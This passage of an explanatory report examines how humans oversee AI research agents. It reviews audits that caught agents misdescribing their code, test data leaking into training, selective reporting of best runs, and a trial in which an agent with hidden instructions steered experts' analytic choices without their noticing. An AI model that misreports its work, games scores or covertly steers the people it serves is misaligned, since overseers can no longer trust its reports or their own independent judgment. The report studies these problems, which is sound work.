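An auditor can also run the code and compare the output with the report. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) built ReAgent, a system that compares each claim with the code and then runs the code to check the results against the report. They tested it on 96 projects by an automated research system, using GPT-5.4 as the underlying model. They had excluded another 92 projects as unverifiable, mostly because data or model files were missing.

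The researchers checked by hand and found that 33 of the 96 projects reproduced their reported numbers. In eight of those 33, the agent had misdescribed what the code did. An auditor who only reran the experiments would have passed all eight, but ReAgent caught seven of them by reading the code.

ReAgent also raised many false alarms. The published rates imply that it flagged 39 projects for a mismatch between claims and code, and that 16 of those had none. Its accuracy on this question was 78%, while a tool that never flagged anything would have scored 71%. It was better at judging whether a result could be reproduced, with an accuracy of 91%. It also distinguished failed reproductions from blocked ones. In one project it got 30.66 where the report gave 32.24, but it recorded no mismatch because the difference came from a model file that was actually a saved web page.

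Seven of the 96 projects let test data or correct answers leak into training or model selection. Leakage is especially troublesome because it makes a result look better. An October 2026 study of agents' solutions to 220 data-science tasks found a methodological failure in most of them, and data leakage was associated with higher scores. An overseer who picks the highest-scoring solution may therefore pick one with leakage.

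*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents, about two-thirds of them running on Claude models, wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. One agent found leaked answers in its own submission and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer significant.

In the same experiment, referees that read only the text could not reliably tell faulty drafts from corrected ones. They objected to the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. They raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because the authors had openly disclosed the limitation. A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. The study's main conclusion was overturned by 77 of the 156 major criticisms (49%) and 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%).

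### Traceable numbers from selected analyses

A number can pass all these checks and still be used to support a false claim. In the 936-agent experiment, 552 abstracts reported no significant effect, and 68% of those treated this as proof that no effect existed. The numbers in those abstracts may be accurate even though the wording overstates the result.

Selection is harder to detect. GPT-6-Luna's false findings about the employment programme would pass a provenance check, because the model's scripts produced those numbers from the data. So would results from agents that choose among defensible analyses to suit a persona.

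In the original judgments of the 135 papers, only 5% of the answers about selective reporting were unfavourable. This is weak reassurance because GPT-6-Astra, like the transcript auditor in the football study, examined one project at a time.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a clearer case from InnovationEval, a test of AI research that Epoch AI published in October 2026. Agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, mentioning the selection only in passing or not at all. The scores came from real runs, but little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed the disallowed selection.

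## Fifty experts and a steered agent: the limits of human review

Replays, m-values and provenance checks all examine what an agent did. An overseer might instead rely on a qualified person who works alongside the agent and makes the important choices. Human reviewers passed most of the biased immigration analyses, but they saw only summaries of finished work, whereas someone present at each decision can ask for a different option. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and offers advice while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

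Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested that assumption in a randomised trial. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, to analyse a dataset with Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8. The median participant took 65 minutes.

The data described an advisory service at a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of the members had chosen to enrol, so enrolled farms may have differed from the rest in other ways. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or stop it. Its test was whether the service raised productivity by about 3–4%, but the board had not defined productivity.

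### A coin flip at every fork

The participants had to make four analytic decisions, each with two defensible options. Each decision could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

| Fork | Options | Participants who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
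| How to weight the farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time in enrolled and other farms, or compare their levels after statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms the estimate should cover | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% |

The choice at the first fork could change the result. Suppose that, on the service's advice, a farm with 100 hectares spends more on seed and fertiliser. Its harvest rises from 500 to 525 tonnes, and its operating costs rise from $100,000 to $104,000. Yield per hectare rises by 5%, which passes the board's test, but yield per dollar rises by only 1%, which fails. An agent could honestly argue for the first measure because land is scarce, or for the second because a bigger harvest is worth less if it costs more to grow.

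A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each participant at each fork. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat that option as its own view, raise it at the right moment and make the strongest honest case for it. The agent could not lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could drop that view if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants did not know about the coin flips.

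Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the researchers also compared how often participants picked an option when the agent favoured it with how often they picked it when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, participants would have made the same choice either way, and about half of those choices happened to match the agent's, which brings the total to 86%.

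Much of this deference probably came from participants who had not yet formed a judgment, rather than from participants who changed their minds. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, says the agent gave its view on 77% of decisions before the participant had taken a position. On 39% of decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option.

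### Two routes to the recommendation

A fifth coin flip determined whether the agent would favour extending the service or stopping it. When the agent favoured extension, 54% of participants recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured stopping. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the effect at 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). They suggest that by this stage participants' recommendations depended mostly on whether the estimate was above or below the board's threshold.

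The estimate of the direct effect is imprecise because each participant made only one recommendation, so this result does not show that the effect is small. A symmetrical interval centred on 17 that includes zero must also include 34.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers tried to predict each participant's recommendation to extend or stop the service using only the agent's leans on the four earlier forks. They predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time, so using the leans eliminated more than half of the errors.

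The 17-point figure measures the effect of the agent arguing for a recommendation. The 82% figure also includes the agent's earlier influence through leanings that shape the choices behind the estimate, which then points to a recommendation. An agent could therefore largely determine the board's decision without expressing a view on it.

The 82% figure is weaker evidence than the 72-point effect because the researchers did not preregister this analysis, and a rule with four inputs can fit 50 or fewer recommendations partly by luck. But coin flips determined the leans, so the participants' skills or opinions cannot explain any real link between the leans and the recommendations.

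### Reasons that leave out the agent

After the task, participants explained each choice in a questionnaire, without access to their conversation with the agent. 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Participants who had followed the agent at every fork were about as confident in their conclusion as those who had resisted at least once (71 and 73 on a 100-point scale).

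The participants may have answered sincerely. The questionnaire asked why they had preferred one option, and someone who finds an argument convincing can honestly give it as their reason. Some might also have thought of the same argument without help. Herdağdelen and colleagues cannot tell whether participants were persuaded or just went along. In either case, an overseer needs to know that most of these choices would have been different if the coin had landed the other way, and the explanations left that out.

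The same gap appears without AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave students and estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had an average of seven to nine years' experience, but the listed price influenced their valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, while the estate agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgment.

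Asking users whether the AI was helpful doesn't reveal its influence either. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports an experiment with 233 people, some of whom consulted an AI adviser with a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. In financial scenarios, these advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points, yet 79% to 87% of participants called them helpful. The promoted options were designed to be inferior, so this is a more harmful kind of influence than swaying the choice between two defensible measures of productivity.

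### Deference without error

Both options at each fork were defensible, so researchers' usual test for overreliance on AI, whether people accept wrong advice, does not apply here. An analyst who knows little about farming may be right to accept a well-argued suggestion, and a reviewer looking for mistakes will not find any.

The participants also made fewer errors than analysts who worked without AI. Reviewers who did not know who had used the agent found serious faults in 3 of the 50 analyses done with it (6%) and in 6 of the 11 done without it (55%). The 11 analysts had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the participants in other ways. Still, taking the agent away to prevent barely considered choices could lead to more results that are simply wrong.

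In a study reported in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals used the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts completed less, but more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output. Expertise may help people find errors without protecting them from one-sided advice. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that in the farming trial, none of experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably changed how far participants followed the agent. With only 50 participants, though, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference.

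An organisation that asks an analyst to sign a report usually takes the signature as evidence of independent judgment. If analysts defer to the agent, however, the overseer cannot assume that a second opinion went into the analysis, even when the analyst has checked the code and can defend every choice.

### One task and one afternoon

The effect on the four decisions is too large to be due to chance, even in a small sample, but it may not be as large in other settings. The participants knew the methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. An agricultural economist might already have a firm view about yield per hectare. The cooperative was also fictional. Nobody would lose money or have to defend the recommendation to farmers, so participants had less reason to argue with the agent or spend time on alternatives.

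Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration weakens the protection preregistration usually gives, but it is unlikely to explain a 72-point effect.

The most important limit is that the researchers told the agent which side to favor. An ordinary agent may argue less forcefully, but it does not choose at random. In a separate check, an agent that wasn't told which side to favor picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Nesta, a British innovation charity, found a similar pattern when it asked an agent to estimate the effects of survey features. The agent reported individual-level effects whenever it used R and population-level effects whenever it used Python. Nesta attributes the difference to the most popular software library in each language, which is unrelated to the research question.

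A shared default could make separate analysts look more independent than they are. Suppose two analysts are choosing between two options, and each follows their agent's default 86% of the time. They will agree about 76% of the time if the agents have the same default (0.86² + 0.14²), but only 24% of the time if the defaults are opposite. If an overseer hires a second analyst who uses the same agent, any agreement between the analysts may therefore come mostly from the agent.

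### Remedies and their evidence

The trial did not test any remedy, but some of its results bear on whether having analysts record their choices before the agent gives its view would help. In 38 cases, a participant had already stated a preference. These participants switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. The agent's lean therefore shifted their choices by about 53 points, compared with 72 points across all decisions. Stating a view first may offer some protection, but 38 cases are few, and people who volunteer an opinion may be harder to persuade anyway.

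One participant spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before using the agent. The agent wrote the code, then argued for changes at two forks, and the participant accepted them. The plan did not prevent this deference, but anyone who compared it with the final analysis could see where the agent had changed the outcome. Recording choices first is therefore more promising for keeping an accurate record than for keeping the analyst independent, and it works only for forks the analyst has already noticed.

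Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first, or present the best argument for each option. An overseer could also give the analyst two agents that lean opposite ways. Miao and colleagues showed that agents with opposing beliefs can produce different analyses of the same data, but they did not study how a person chooses between them. If analysts tend to follow whichever agent speaks first, the order of the arguments would influence their choice in place of the coin flip. A trial could test this by randomising which agent speaks first.

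Disclosing the prompts and the agent's advice would let others see the agent's influence on analysts, though it would not make the analysts more independent. The researchers could trace the agent's arguments in the participants' answers only because they had the conversations. Scientists want such records too. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, a study by the AI research institute Ai2 based on interviews with 17 researchers, concluded that anyone who delegates an analysis needs to know which methods the agent used and which files it opened. Ai2 has proposed tests of agents' conduct but has not yet developed them, according to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents*.

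Publishing the prompt would have exposed the assigned leans in the trial, but it cannot reveal a default that no prompt mentions. An overseer can find such a default only by running the agent several times without the analyst and seeing which options it keeps choosing. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, suggests giving the agent standing instructions to point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. This is easy to try, but Turner gives no evidence that it reduces deference.

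Some of these choices should not have been left to either the analyst or the agent. Three of the four define the estimand: the measure of productivity, the weighting and the farms to cover. Only the method of comparison is mainly a statistical question. If the board had asked for the average gain in yield per hectare on enrolled farms, with every farm counted equally, the agent would have had much less room to steer the result. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) offers limited support for specifying the estimand in this way. In an experiment on medical data with the model GLM-5.2, the researchers added the target estimand to the prompt and concluded that such clear signals may make an agent's choices less sensitive to how the user frames the request. They did not test whether the same signals make a human analyst less deferential.

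If the board cannot choose between the options, the analyst can run a multiverse analysis of all 16 specifications and report how many pass the 3–4% test and which choices determine whether they pass. The agent's lean would then affect the result less, but the analyst still has to make sure the list of forks is complete. Nesta's staff had found that the data in an earlier analysis violated core assumptions of the statistical model, but when Nesta had agents redo that analysis, none of their runs reached that conclusion.
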